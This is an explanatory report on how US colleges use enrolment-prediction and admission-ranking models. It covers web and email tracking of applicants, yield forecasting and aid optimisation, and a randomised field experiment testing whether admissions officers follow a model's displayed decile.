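Hundreds of American colleges also use models that estimate which students will apply and which will enrol if admitted, rather than predicting selectors' decisions. Colleges use these models in enrolment management, the work of recruiting and financing an entering class of the right size and composition. In a 2015 survey by Educause, an association for technology in higher education, over 75% of institutions used analytics for enrolment management. Brookings, which cites that figure, estimated in 2021 that at least 700 institutions were using enrolment algorithms, most of them bought from vendors.

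An enrolment score predicts whether an applicant will enrol rather than judging merit, so it matters whether the people who decide on admission see it. Vendors and colleges have described the tracking and forecasting in some detail, but they have said much less about whether those people see the scores.

### Tying web visits to a named person

Colleges start collecting data before a student applies. The College Board, which runs the SAT, began selling lists of prospective students in 1972, according to Jaquette and Salazar (2026). A college sets search filters and receives contact details for the students who match. It can then email them and record how they respond.

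One widely available tool for this is Ping, part of the admissions platform Slate. Technolutions' *Ping Overview* (2026), the manufacturer's guide, explains how it works. Suppose a student, Maya, reads a college's financial aid page in September without giving her name. Code on the page puts a cookie with a random identifier in her browser. When she leaves, the code sends back the page address, the time, the length of her visit, her IP address and her browser type. The college can't yet tell who she is. In October she clicks a link in an email from the college. Slate has a record of who was sent that email, so the click connects her browser to her name. Overnight the software matches the September visit to her and adds it to her record.

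Opening an email or logging in to check an application has the same effect. Ping deletes visits it can't match after 90 days and keeps the others indefinitely, unless the college sets a shorter limit. Each college has its own cookie, so a college can't see which others Maya has been reading about.

The record can be a poor measure of interest. Ping respects a browser's Do Not Track setting, so a student who has turned it on can read the site often and appear never to have visited. Siblings who use the same browser share its cookie, so one sibling's visits may be attributed to the other.

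Staff can look up these visits for individual students. *Track Your Efforts* (Besse and Robinson, 2023), a presentation for college marketing staff, includes them on a student's timeline in Slate. Capture Higher Ed, another vendor, has announced a link that brings its own "engagement scores" into Slate. In *When Did College Admissions Get So Corporate?*, Jon Boeckenstedt, who ran enrolment management at Oregon State University as vice provost, classes campus visits as overt signs of interest, and opened emails and web visits as covert ones. An applicant who has heard that colleges value interest can arrange a campus visit, but is less likely to know that opening an email counts.

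### Calculating the score

To build the model, the college or its vendor combines the behavioural records with grades, test scores, home addresses, demographic information, the amount of aid the college offered, and data from the FAFSA, the federal application for student aid. CERPP's *Algorithms and Analytics in Service of Institutional Mission* (2023), slides from a panel of enrolment managers at the University of Southern California, states that the model needs three to five years of data. The college or vendor trains the model on applicants admitted in those years, including those who didn't enrol. According to Brookings, vendors most often cite logistic regression as their method.

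An invented formula shows how much behaviour can matter. For students with one particular set of grades, income and home region, let

$$z = -2.2 + 1.2v + 0.02m$$

where $v$ is 1 for a student who has visited the campus and $m$ is the percentage of the college's emails that the student has opened. A student who has done neither has a predicted chance of enrolling of 10%. A visit alone raises it to 27%, and so does opening 60% of the emails. A student who has done both has a 55% chance. All four students have the same academic record.

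Colleges may convert such probabilities into a simpler scale. Business Insider's *College admissions teams are ranking students on a 0-10 scale* describes scores for how likely a student is to apply or enrol.

Predictions for individual applicants are often wrong. Brookings notes that 80% of applicants apply to at least three colleges and 36% to at least seven, and the model has no data on what the other colleges will offer. CERPP claims in its slides that AI-based models can predict individual behaviour, but gives no results to support this. Predictions for a whole class are more reliable because many of the individual errors cancel out.

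### Forecasting the size of the class

A hypothetical college has 10,000 applicants and 1,000 places. Its officers have rated every file, and its model estimates a 40% chance of enrolling for applicants who have shown interest and 15% for those who haven't. The college could make offers to the 4,000 applicants with the highest ratings (List A). Or it could keep the 1,600 applicants on List A who have shown interest, drop the other 2,400, and add 900 interested applicants with lower ratings (List B).

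| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to interested applicants | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Offers to other applicants | 2,400 | 0 |
| Expected to enrol | 640 + 360 = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Yield | 25% | 40% |
| Share of applicants admitted | 40% | 25% |

Both lists fill the class. List B makes the college look more selective and more popular, but it replaces about 360 of the students who would have enrolled under List A with 360 who have lower ratings.

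List B is hardly any safer than List A. If the probabilities are right and students decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is 26 students for List A and 24 for List B, so either class would probably come within about 50 students of its target. The larger danger with either list is that all the probabilities are wrong in the same direction, for example because a competing university has raised its scholarships.

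A college needs to predict its yield. If it made 2,500 offers expecting 40% to accept, and only 25% did, it would have 375 empty places. Colleges defend their models mainly on these grounds. Boeckenstedt recalls that by 1990 they were running such forecasts overnight on mainframes, and calls this "the essence of responsible planning". According to CERPP's slides, only 100 of more than 2,200 four-year colleges accept fewer than 31% of their applicants. Many of the rest use analytics to secure the students and revenue they need to operate.

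Brookings accepts much of this. Most colleges depend on tuition, and average yield fell by nearly 15 percentage points between 2007 and 2017, to 33.7%. Colleges also have to provide enough courses and student housing. But the need for a forecast doesn't justify List B, because an analyst can forecast enrolment for any list after the officers have chosen it. The analyst can then tell them how many offers to make in total, so nobody reading Maya's file needs to know her chance of enrolling.

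### Recruitment

A score can determine how much attention a college gives students before they apply. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes colleges collecting details from students who express interest and passing this information to companies that group the students for targeted promotion. The college may send more brochures to students with high scores, or have its staff spend more time on them. *Applications of supervised learning techniques on undergraduate admissions data* (2016) proposed using predictions in a similar way to allocate admissions counsellors' time. Its models were trained to predict which applicants a college would admit and which of those would enrol.

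Recruitment scores influence who applies, an effect that studies of officers reading applications won't detect. The scores can be self-confirming, because a student with a high score gets more emails and calls, and so has more chances to respond in ways that count as interest. Brookings also warns of feedback from yearly retraining.

There is good evidence that recruitment scores reach admissions offices. An official of an admissions office association told GAO that these offices are the main users of education scores, for purposes including finding desirable recruits and "predicting retention and admissions". This doesn't show that officers consult the scores when deciding whom to admit. At many colleges, though, the officer who recruits in a region also reads applications from it, and may remember which students the software marked as promising.

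### The size of aid offers

After admitting students, colleges use the model to decide how much financial aid to offer them. Brookings describes two steps. First, the model predicts how likely each admitted student is to enrol at different prices. Then staff or an optimisation program compares ways of distributing the money and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

Suppose the college has one $5,000 scholarship left. It would raise Maya's predicted chance of enrolling from 55% to 58%, and another student Leo's from 10% to 25%. To maximise enrolment, the college would give the scholarship to Leo. Maya's campus visit and opened emails made her look likely to enrol even without it.

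Staff usually work out a few aid plans by hand, such as $5,000 for the bottom third of admitted students by grades and test scores, $10,000 for the middle third and $15,000 for the top third. A computer program can test thousands of plans. In a study described by Brookings, University of Washington researchers used such a program at a large public university. Yield among out-of-state applicants rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, even though the new plan gave out less aid.

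GAO notes that a college that offers a student no more aid than it needs to may have money left for others. Brookings thinks total aid is more likely to fall, and objects that colleges optimise for enrolment rather than graduation. In one study it cites, an extra $1,000 in merit aid raised a student's odds of graduating by about 0.9%.

In this use, information seems to flow mostly from the admissions officer to the model. Offices usually set scholarships separately from admission, and the University of Washington researchers required their program to give more merit aid to applicants whom staff had rated higher. An officer's rating can therefore affect the price an applicant pays even if the officer never sees a price prediction.

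College leaders also say they overrule the advice. The House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025), a news report on the committee's website, quotes Georgia Nugent, a former president of Kenyon College and Illinois Wesleyan University. "We didn't just blindly take what the algorithm said," Nugent said, and added that some suggestions had conflicted with the institution's values. The two largest vendors, EAB and Ruffalo Noel Levitz, had both worked for colleges that employed Nugent. EAB, which has more than 350 clients, advertises up to 200 variables for setting an admitted student's price. Nugent was speaking about institutional policy, which a president can see. A junior staff member with hundreds of offers to send may find it harder to disagree with the algorithm.

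In an older case, Inside Higher Ed reported that the consulting firm Maguire had told Indiana State University it could charge more to the students most interested in attending. The firm inferred interest partly from where applicants had placed the university in the list of colleges on their FAFSA. Both Maguire and the university said the university was not acting on this advice.

### Admission decisions

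Brookings recommends keeping predicted enrolment out of admission decisions because it "can only distract" from whether an applicant deserves a place. It also recommends that only people judge the quality of applications. Brookings gives no example of a college where an officer rejected someone because of an enrolment score, but List B shows how that could happen.

New America's *Equity and Predictive Analytics in Enrollment Management* (2021) makes the stronger claim that four-year colleges increasingly use AI to decide whom to admit, but names no college that does so. Its companion article on automation argues more carefully that a student who can't afford to travel, or who works at weekends, may miss the campus tour. A model then rates the student as unlikely to enrol, and the student could lose an offer as a result. Brookings adds the case of a blind applicant who can't use a badly designed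 website and therefore seems uninterested.

The two organisations differ on the remedy. New America's *The Iron Triangle of College Admissions* would let enrolment managers keep using models to build a class, but have them compare several statistical strategies and favour those that promote racial diversity. The US Supreme Court has since ruled against race-conscious admissions. New America's *The Story the Enrollment Management Industry Likes to Tell* criticises the companies that market these strategies and describes many admissions officers as well-meaning people who would like a more diverse campus.

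The best evidence that interest affects admission comes from a study that did not involve enrolment scores. *Demonstrated interest* (Dearden, Li and colleagues, 2017) used records of every contact that applicants had made with the admissions office of a selective, medium-sized university. The sample covered 12,501 applicants over two admission cycles and excluded those who applied early. Lehigh University, where three of the four economists worked, summarised the results in *Signaling Behavior in College Admissions*. An on-site contact such as a campus tour raised the chance of admission by about 34 percentage points for applicants in the top quarter of SAT scores, and by about 22 points for those in the next quarter.

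Some of this gap may reflect other differences between the applicants. The economists found that people who make contact tend to be stronger candidates, and some of that strength may show in essays or recommendations that aren't in the data. But the pattern fits a concern with yield. Applicants with the highest test scores tend to have the most competing offers, so a college that worries about rejection has the most reason to look for signs of interest among them. Lower-scoring applicants might also gain less from a visit because the university would have rejected most of them anyway. The data seem to date from around 2006–07, and the study can't show how officers would respond to a model's score today.

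Admissions software makes it easy to show admissions officers an enrolment score. Drexel University's *Slate* describes a single platform on which the university reviews application materials, makes decisions, communicates with applicants and analyses their data. Whether an application reader at Drexel can see an applicant's web visits, or any score based on them, depends on how the university has set up its screens and permissions, which the description doesn't cover.

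Ithaca College in New York came closer to acknowledging that data on applicants' behaviour played a role in selection. It began collecting social media data in 2007, when it launched a Facebook-like website for applicants, and analysed data with a program from IBM. Its former enrolment head, Eric Maguire, told PBS that using data "as a part of the selection process" had increased the number of students who stayed after their first year. His phrase could mean that officers saw a prediction beside each file, or that the college had learned which kinds of students to recruit.

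A score might also affect admission without any reader seeing it. According to New America, the team that shapes a class can include institutional leaders, researchers and private contractors as well as admissions officers. The officers might recommend everyone on List A, and a manager might then remove applicants with a low predicted yield before the letters go out. Boeckenstedt, who has over 35 years in the field, says only that colleges with very low admission rates "might" use sophisticated models to allocate places in order to raise yield. An investigator could test for this by comparing officers' recommendations with the final decisions and checking whether the applicants who were removed had unusually low enrolment scores.

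In October 2025 the chairs of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and two colleagues wrote to the vendor EAB as part of an inquiry into whether shared algorithms let colleges coordinate their prices. They asked the company to identify every algorithm it offers for recruitment, pricing, financial aid or admissions, the data behind each one, and the colleges that use it (Grassley, Jordan and colleagues, 2025). They set a deadline of 15 October, but EAB does not appear to have published a reply.

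## A ranking model at a selective US university

Enrolment vendors publish little about what admissions officers see, but one selective, engineering-focused American university gave researchers its application data, adopted a ranking model they built, and let them publish several studies without naming it. The model predicts past admission decisions, as GRADE did in Texas. Unlike GRADE, it doesn't determine how many reviews a file gets, and two people still read every application.

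### Why the university wanted a model

Before the pandemic, the admissions office sorted applications into top, middle and bottom pools, using a rule that relied on SAT and ACT scores. Readers read every application, starting with the top pool. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, report that in 2019–20 the top pool contained 57% of applicants and 83% of those the university admitted. Officers were clearly not just admitting people in order of test scores, because the admitted class differed considerably from the top pool. Women made up 29% of the pool and 51% of the class. Under-represented minorities, a category that covers Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants on the Common Application (the shared online form for applying to American colleges), made up 9% of the pool and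 30% of the class.

The university went test-optional in 2020–21. The share of regular-round applicants who sent SAT or ACT scores fell from 92% to an average of 67%, so the old rule no longer worked for about a third of them. Colleges received 6.6 million first-year applications through the Common Application in 2021–22, 21% more than two years earlier. According to Lee and colleagues (2026), the office had already decided it needed a new scoring tool, and worked with the researchers instead of inventing another rule of its own.

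### From application form to decile

The researchers built a prototype from 13,248 applications submitted in 2019–20, the last cycle in which all applicants had to report test scores. They left out the SAT, ACT and English-language scores to imitate a test-optional year. The inputs included grades, class rank, current courses, Advanced Placement results, optional SAT subject tests, intended major, honours, disciplinary records, and extracurricular activities with the hours spent on them. They also included legacy status (a family connection to the university) and demographics such as gender, race, citizenship and parents' education.

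The researchers removed names, addresses and the names of high schools. They had no access to recommendation letters, transcripts, school reports or the essays written specifically for this university. It is unclear whether the prototype used the general personal essay, because the 2023 paper lists it among the available data but later lists personal essays as missing from the model. The versions the university put into use did draw on essays, according to the 2026 paper.

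The software then turned the form into numbers. Each common answer to a multiple-choice question became a separate yes-or-no column. For descriptions of activities and honours, the software scored each word or pair of words higher if the applicant used it often and other applicants rarely did. Blank answers got their own marker, so an empty field could also change a prediction. This produced 1,434 columns for each applicant.

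The target was 1 for anyone the university had admitted, including conditionally, and 0 for everyone else. A wait-listed applicant whom the officers would have admitted with more room therefore counted the same as one they had rejected immediately. The researchers argue that past admission is a suitable target for a tool that helps the same office organise its reading. University grades would not capture the other goals officers have when they choose a class.

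The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, as the Zucker researchers did. Each small tree corrects part of the error left by the trees before it. About 11.5% of the applicants in the training data had been successful, so the model starts by giving everyone that probability. Suppose the first tree finds a group with high class ranks and advanced physics courses, 30% of whom got in. With the software's default settings, the model raises the group's probability only to about 13.5%. The next tree corrects part of the remaining error, and may split the group by intended major. After a hundred trees, an applicant's probability reflects many combinations of answers. The small steps make an accidental pattern in the data less likely to dominate the result.

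Finally, the software converts the probabilities into deciles, which the 2023 paper calls pools. Lee and colleagues wanted officers to see the pools instead of individual probabilities, because a probability can be accurate for a pool but wrong for every applicant in it. If 90% of a pool gets in, for example, nine out of ten applicants might have been certain to succeed and the tenth certain to fail, for reasons the model can't detect. They proposed telling officers the expected admission rate of each pool, but in the system the university adopted, officers see a decile beside each applicant's file.

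The published accounts differ slightly on when the office adopted the scores. Kizilcec and several co-authors wrote in a June 2024 preprint that the office had "explored" using them, but changed this to "implemented" in the published version. According to the 2026 paper, officers used them in the 2021–22 cycle.

### Comparison with the test-score rule

The researchers set aside a random fifth of the applications to test the prototype. These came from 2,650 people, of whom the university had admitted 309. The old rule had placed 1,509 of the 2,650 in the top pool, so the researchers formed a pool of the same size from the applicants with the highest predicted probabilities.

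| | All applicants | Old rule's top pool | Model's top pool | Admitted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of admitted applicants found | 100% | 82.5% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Under-represented minorities | 14.6% | 8.7% | 22.9% | 26.9% |
| Women | 29.2% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Legacy applicants | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 9.1% |

The model's top pool contained 284 of the 309 admitted applicants, 29 more than the old rule's. Its bottom pool contained 14 of them, compared with 30 under the old rule. But a random draw of the same size as the top pool would have contained 57% of those admitted. The researchers also trained and tested the model on decisions from the same year, which probably overstates how well it would do in a new one. On the other hand, officers had read the old rule's top pool first, which may have helped the applicants in it get in.

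When the researchers put the required test scores back, the share of admitted applicants the model found rose only to 92.6%, so the scores added little to what the rest of the form already provided. Removing demographic details had a larger effect. Without race, sex, income, parents' education, citizenship, region and similar items, the model found 87.1% of admitted applicants. The share of women in its top pool fell to 31.5%, and the share of under-represented minorities fell to 14.6%, the same as their share of all applicants. About half of the model's advantage over the old rule therefore came from knowing applicants' backgrounds.

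The predicted admission rate for each of the ten pools was close to the actual rate, but the predictions were less informative for individuals. Most rejected applicants had low predicted probabilities of admission, while the probabilities for admitted applicants were spread over the whole range. Like GRADE, the model was better at identifying applicants the office would reject than those it would admit. The researchers think this is because decisions depended heavily on material the model didn't have, such as recommendation letters.

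For the 2021–22 cycle, Lee and colleagues trained two new versions of the model, one on applications from 2020–21 and the other on applications from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. The two versions had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on held-out regular-round applications from 2020–21, and 0.81 and 0.82 on early-round applications from 2021–22. Among that year's regular-round applicants, the average decile was about 3.0 for international applicants and 6.4 for domestic applicants, and 6.7 for women and 4.9 for men. The groups may have differed in their records as well as in how past officers treated them, so these averages don't show that the model was unfair. But when an officer sees a 3 beside an international application, the score may mainly reflect the university's low admission rate for international students.

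### Removing race from the inputs

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues took the ruling to mean that universities must remove race from such models, and simulated the effect of removing it. They trained a model on 44,293 regular-round applications from three cycles and tested it on 15,540 from 2022–23. This time the top pool was the highest-ranked 20% of applicants, whose applications the office wants to read first.

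The researchers then retrained the model without the 12 inputs that describe race and ethnicity. For comparison, they trained one version without the applicant's intended major and another without 29 inputs that applicants can't control, including race, sex, citizenship, family background and type of school.

| Inputs | Under-represented minorities in top pool | Low-income applicants | First in family to attend college | Admitted or wait-listed by the university |
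|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Without race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Without intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Without all uncontrollable inputs | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

The top pool had about 3,100 places, so removing race took roughly 1,000 under-represented minority applicants out of it. The model put about 65% of all such applicants in the top pool with race included, and about 25% without it. These groups made up 51% of the people the university actually admitted, so the ranking that included race reflected the university's own preferences with little or no exaggeration. Removing intended major hardly changed the make-up of the pool, although major is also important to an engineering-focused university with limited room in popular subjects.

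The claim that academic merit did not improve depends on two measures: the share of the top pool that the university had admitted or wait-listed, and the average percentile of applicants' SAT or ACT scores. The average percentile rose from 97.0 to 97.8 when the researchers removed race from the model, which they equate to the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The first measure relies on the same office's judgment, and the second covers only applicants who sent scores. Neither measures how well the students would have done at university. A supporter of the ruling could also accept both results, since the objection to using race was mainly about equal treatment, not raising scores.

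The simulation reordered the files, but no officer read them in the new order. After talking to the admissions team, Jinsook Lee and colleagues assumed that officers fill the class as they read, so places can run out before the officers reach some good candidates. The researchers had no data to estimate how often this happens.

Removing race from the inputs also does not remove its influence on the target, because officers made the past decisions under affirmative action. The researchers note that training on those decisions could arguably continue the old policy, in breach of the ruling. They therefore tried a target that also counted wait-listed applicants as successes. Under-represented minorities made up only 21% of admitted and wait-listed applicants combined, so this target depends less on affirmative action. With all inputs included, the new model put fewer minority applicants in the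 top pool than the original had, and removing race reduced their share further.

### Different scores from equally accurate models

Even if a university keeps the same inputs and target, an applicant's rank can depend on which past applications are in the training data. In an invented example, a university has records of 12 past applicants. Six had won a robotics prize and six had published a poem, and the university admitted three from each group. An analyst trains two models, each on 12 records drawn at random from these, with repeats allowed. In the first draw, four of the six prize-winners had been admitted, and in the second, four of the six poets had. Both models then score four new applicants. In both, Dana's excellent grades raise her score and Goran's weak grades lower his.

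| New applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, excellent grades | 80% | 80% | Admit |
| Eli, robotics prize | 67% | 50% | Reject |
| Farah, published poem | 50% | 67% | Reject |
| Goran, weak grades | 20% | 20% | Admit |

If the top pool has two places, model 1 fills them with Dana and Eli, and model 2 with Dana and Farah. Each model's top pool includes one of the two people whom the officers admit, so the models are equally accurate. Whether Eli makes the top pool depends entirely on the draw. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity.

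Jinsook Lee and colleagues measured the effect with a bootstrap test. They drew 1,000 random samples from the real training data, allowing repeats as in the example, and trained a model on each. For every applicant they then calculated a quantity called self-consistency:

$$sc = 1 - \frac{2 M_0 M_1}{M(M-1)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $M_1$ is how many put the applicant in the top pool, and $M_0$ is how many don't. The result, $sc$, is the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about the applicant. If 500 of the 1,000 models put someone in the top pool, $sc$ is about 0.5. If 975 do, it is about 0.95, which the researchers set as the threshold for a consistent result.

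By this standard, 9% of applicants were consistently in the top pool and 60% were consistently outside it. The other 31% had what the researchers call arbitrary outcomes. The top pool holds 20% of applicants, so even a perfectly stable model could not put more than 20% there consistently. Still, more than half of the places in any one model's top pool went to applicants whom other models would sometimes have left out. When the inputs did not include race, 5% were consistently in the top pool and 42% had arbitrary outcomes.

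The word "arbitrary" covers a wide range of cases. An applicant whom 950 of the 1,000 models put in the top pool has an $sc$ of about 0.90 and so is classed as arbitrary along with Eli, whose place is close to a coin toss. A ranking can also be stable without being good. The researchers tried a fixed rule that ordered applicants by their highest maths course and then by test score. It gave the same order every time, but the university had admitted or wait-listed only 37% of the applicants in the rule's top pool, compared with 47% of those in the model's.

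The two versions that the university used in 2021–22 also disagreed often, giving different deciles to 73.2% of applicants. Judging by the figures in the 2026 paper, about a fifth got scores at least three deciles apart. Some of this disagreement reflects real changes in admissions between years, since one version was trained on an extra cycle. Disagreement was most common in the middle deciles. The disagreement may have done applicants little harm, because officers' decisions in that year's experiment did not detectably depend on which version's score they saw.

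Bagging, which averages the predictions of many models trained on different samples, would make the scores steadier. In the example, Eli and Farah would then get nearly the same probability, since the past records give no reason to prefer either. Jinsook Lee and colleagues suggest bagging for future work.

### Limited places and a changing pool

Such a model calculates each applicant's probability of admission from that person's own file. But admission also depends on who else applies. If the university needs one more cellist for its orchestra, a good cellist's chances fall when a better one applies. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) examines how much harder this makes prediction.

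They use two measures. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one new person applies. Variability, in its simplest form, is the number of different admitted people a newcomer could displace, depending on who the newcomer is. In a programme that fills its places by average grade, a newcomer with a high average always displaces the admitted person with the lowest, so both measures are 1.

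A programme might give half its places to the applicants with the best English marks and the other half to those with the best maths marks. A newcomer with top marks in English might then displace Ivan but not Julia, while one with top marks in maths might displace Julia but not Ivan. A single ranking can't reproduce this, because it would have to put Ivan below Julia to get the first case right and Julia below Ivan to get the second right. Variability is 2 here, although each newcomer still displaces only one person.

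Instability can be higher if applicants need to fit together. Dong and colleagues imagine a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and fills any spare places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits the new cellist and a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and two bassists lose their places. The results of three existing applicants change, although their files and the department's policy stay the same.

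Dong and colleagues prove that a model that ranks applicants by a single score can reproduce a selection process exactly only if neither measure exceeds 1. More training data won't remove this limit. At a university that balances subjects, backgrounds and talents, at least one measure is likely to exceed 1, though the model may still predict most decisions.

The researchers used 2021 and 2022 applications to 199 New York City high school programmes, not universities. They simulated the decisions with the programmes' published rules, which they held constant. They trained models on the 2021 applicants, then gradually replaced those applicants with 2022 applicants. Accuracy hardly fell for programmes that rank everyone in one list. It fell more for programmes that reserve places for several groups, and most under an artificial rule with an instability of 5. The models even got worse at predicting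 results for the 2021 applicants they had trained on, because some of those results changed as the competition changed.

A university with holistic review has no published rule to simulate, so the size of this effect there is unknown. The lower AUROC on the university's 2021–22 early round is consistent with the effect, but it could also be lower because early-round applicants promise to enrol if admitted, or because the university accepts a larger share of them.

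### Overlooked applicants and past preferences

The best argument for the model is that the office has to read thousands of files in some order, and the old order was worse. A model can apply the same weights to everyone, whereas a reader's standards may shift over three months. Lee and colleagues also describe the pools as a safety net against overlooking qualified applicants. An officer who is about to reject someone in pool 10 after a quick reading has a reason to look again. However, the bootstrap results weaken the case for consistency, because the weights change when the model is trained on a different sample.

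The safety net also does little for applicants whom past officers undervalued. Like the St George's program, the model would reproduce the officers' low opinion of them, and a low score would not prompt anyone to take a second look. A model can also learn preferences such as the university's preference for legacy applicants. They made up a larger share of the model's top pool than of the old rule's, and removing the demographic inputs left that share at 5.0%. The model's closer match to the admitted class is evidence that it learned the office's priorities, including any that the office would rather drop.

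The researchers accept much of this objection. In 2023 they warned that thoughtless use could "cement existing inequities" and called for regular checks on whether the model still fits the university's values. They also suggested the office could aim to double the admission rate in the lower pools, so that officers would search there for good applicants who don't fit the usual profile. If the officers succeeded, the next version of the model, trained on their decisions, could score similar applicants higher.

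## A randomised test of whether the displayed score changes admissions

In their 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues wrote that measuring the model's full effect on admissions would require a randomised controlled trial. In a field experiment published in 2026, they tested the narrower question of whether an applicant's chance of admission depends on which of two models' scores the officers see. The experiment provides the most direct evidence so far on whether officers follow the score, because the officers were deciding on real applicants.

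### Assigning the score at random

The experiment covered 19,545 applications in the regular round of the 2021–22 cycle. Before anyone read an application, the researchers calculated its decile using two versions of the model, one trained on a single year's decisions (Model 1) and the other on two years' (Model 2). A computerised coin toss then determined which decile officers saw beside the application. They saw Model 1's decile for 9,765 applications and Model 2's for 9,780, and didn't know which model a decile came from.

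Suppose Model 1 gives an applicant called Nadia an 8 and Model 2 gives her a 5. Officers see only one of these scores, so nobody can know how Nadia would have fared with the other. But if 200 applicants have the same pair of scores, and a coin toss decides which score officers see for each applicant, the tosses create two groups of about 100 with equally good essays, letters and grades on average. If the university admits 12 from the group shown with an 8 and nine from the group shown with a 5, the best estimate is that showing the 8 instead of the 5 raises the admission rate by three percentage points.

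Lee and colleagues call the quantity they estimate algorithmic sensitivity. If $S_{i1}$ and $S_{i2}$ are applicant $i$'s scores from the two models, $H_i$ is the higher of them and $L_i$ the lower, then

$$AS = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_i(H_i) - Y_i(L_i) \mid S_{i1} \neq S_{i2}\,\right]$$

where $Y_i(H_i)$ is 1 if the university would admit the applicant with the higher score on display and 0 if it would not, and $Y_i(L_i)$ is the same for the lower score. A value of zero means that the choice of score makes no difference on average. A positive value means that the higher score helps, and a negative value means that officers react against it.

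The researchers estimated the effect separately for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher and for those whom Model 2 scored higher, then averaged the two results. Each comparison is fair because, within each group, the coin toss alone determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower score. Comparing overall admission rates under the two models would not have revealed the effect, because each model gave the higher score to about half of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. Even if officers had followed the scores exactly, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

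The two models gave 14,305 applicants different scores, about two deciles apart on average. The other 5,240 applicants got the same score from both models, so the coin toss did not change what officers saw. This second group serves as a check on the method. As expected, the toss made little difference to their admission rate (0.34 percentage points, standard error 0.79).

### The overall result

| Who gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted with higher score shown | Admitted with lower score shown | Difference (points) | Standard error |
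|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 | 0.48 |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 | 0.46 |
| Both groups combined | 14,305 | about 4.4% | about 4.0% | +0.42 | 0.33 |

Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). If the displayed score had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. This does not mean there is a 21% probability that the score had no effect, a common misreading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against.

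The non-significant result also does not show that the score had no effect. According to *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, about 81% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result may have wrongly taken it to mean there was no effect. An earlier version of the admissions paper came close to this error by describing officers' decisions as "largely invariant" to arbitrary variation in the scores. The later version says that the data do not establish exact invariance.

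A 95% confidence interval shows which effects are reasonably compatible with the data. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

$$0.42 \pm 1.96 \times 0.33 \approx -0.2 \text{ to } 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

Lee and colleagues summarise this as ruling out effects larger than about one percentage point in either direction, but the interval rules out any decrease larger than 0.2 points. An increase of one point would not be negligible, because the university admitted only about 4% of applicants shown with their lower score. For every 1,000 of these applicants, showing the higher score instead might have led to anything from two fewer offers to 11 more. At the upper end, the random choice of which score to show would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

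The experiment does rule out strong deference. If the officers had admitted only applicants shown with a 9 or 10, choosing among them at random, about 27% of that group would have got in, given that the university admitted 5.44% of all applicants. At least 1,882 applicants had a 9 or 10 from one model and an 8 or lower from the other. For each of them, the coin toss would have decided whether the chance of admission was 27% or zero. Across all 14,305 applicants, the average effect would have been at least 3.6 percentage points, more than three times the upper end of the interval.

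A modest effect is much harder to detect. If the true effect were 0.42 points, an experiment of this size would give a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need nearly five times as many applicants with conflicting scores, or about five admission cycles at this university.

The limited number of places also affects what the estimate means. The definition of algorithmic sensitivity assumes that each applicant's result doesn't depend on the scores shown for others, which can't be strictly true when, as Dong and colleagues stress, applicants compete for places. For example, two groups of 1,000 applicants might each get 40 places when officers ignore the scores. If showing higher scores for the first group moves two places to it from the second, the groups get 42 and 38. Their admission rates then differ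 by 0.4 percentage points, although the higher scores raised the first group's rate by only 0.2 points. The university has made no extra offers, so giving everybody a higher score would not help anyone.

### Larger disagreements between the models

If officers give weight to the score, a four-decile difference should affect admission more than a one-decile difference. Lee and colleagues therefore split the applicants by the size of the gap between their two scores. Their published table gives the wrong sign for the differences in admission rates among applicants whom Model 1 scored higher. With a three-decile gap, for example, the university admitted 5.3% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one, a rise of 3.7 points that the table reports as a fall. The figures below are calculated from the admission rates and combine these applicants with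 those whom Model 1 scored lower.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Admitted with higher score shown | Admitted with lower score shown | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 | −1.6 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 | −7.2 to −1.4 |
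| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 | −2.9 to 5.3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects follow no consistent pattern, and cite the supposed fall at three deciles as an example. Correcting the signs weakens their argument. The effect grows steadily as the gap widens from one decile to three, and at two and three deciles it is positive whichever model gave the higher score. At three deciles, the university admitted more than twice the share of applicants when officers saw the higher score rather than the lower one.

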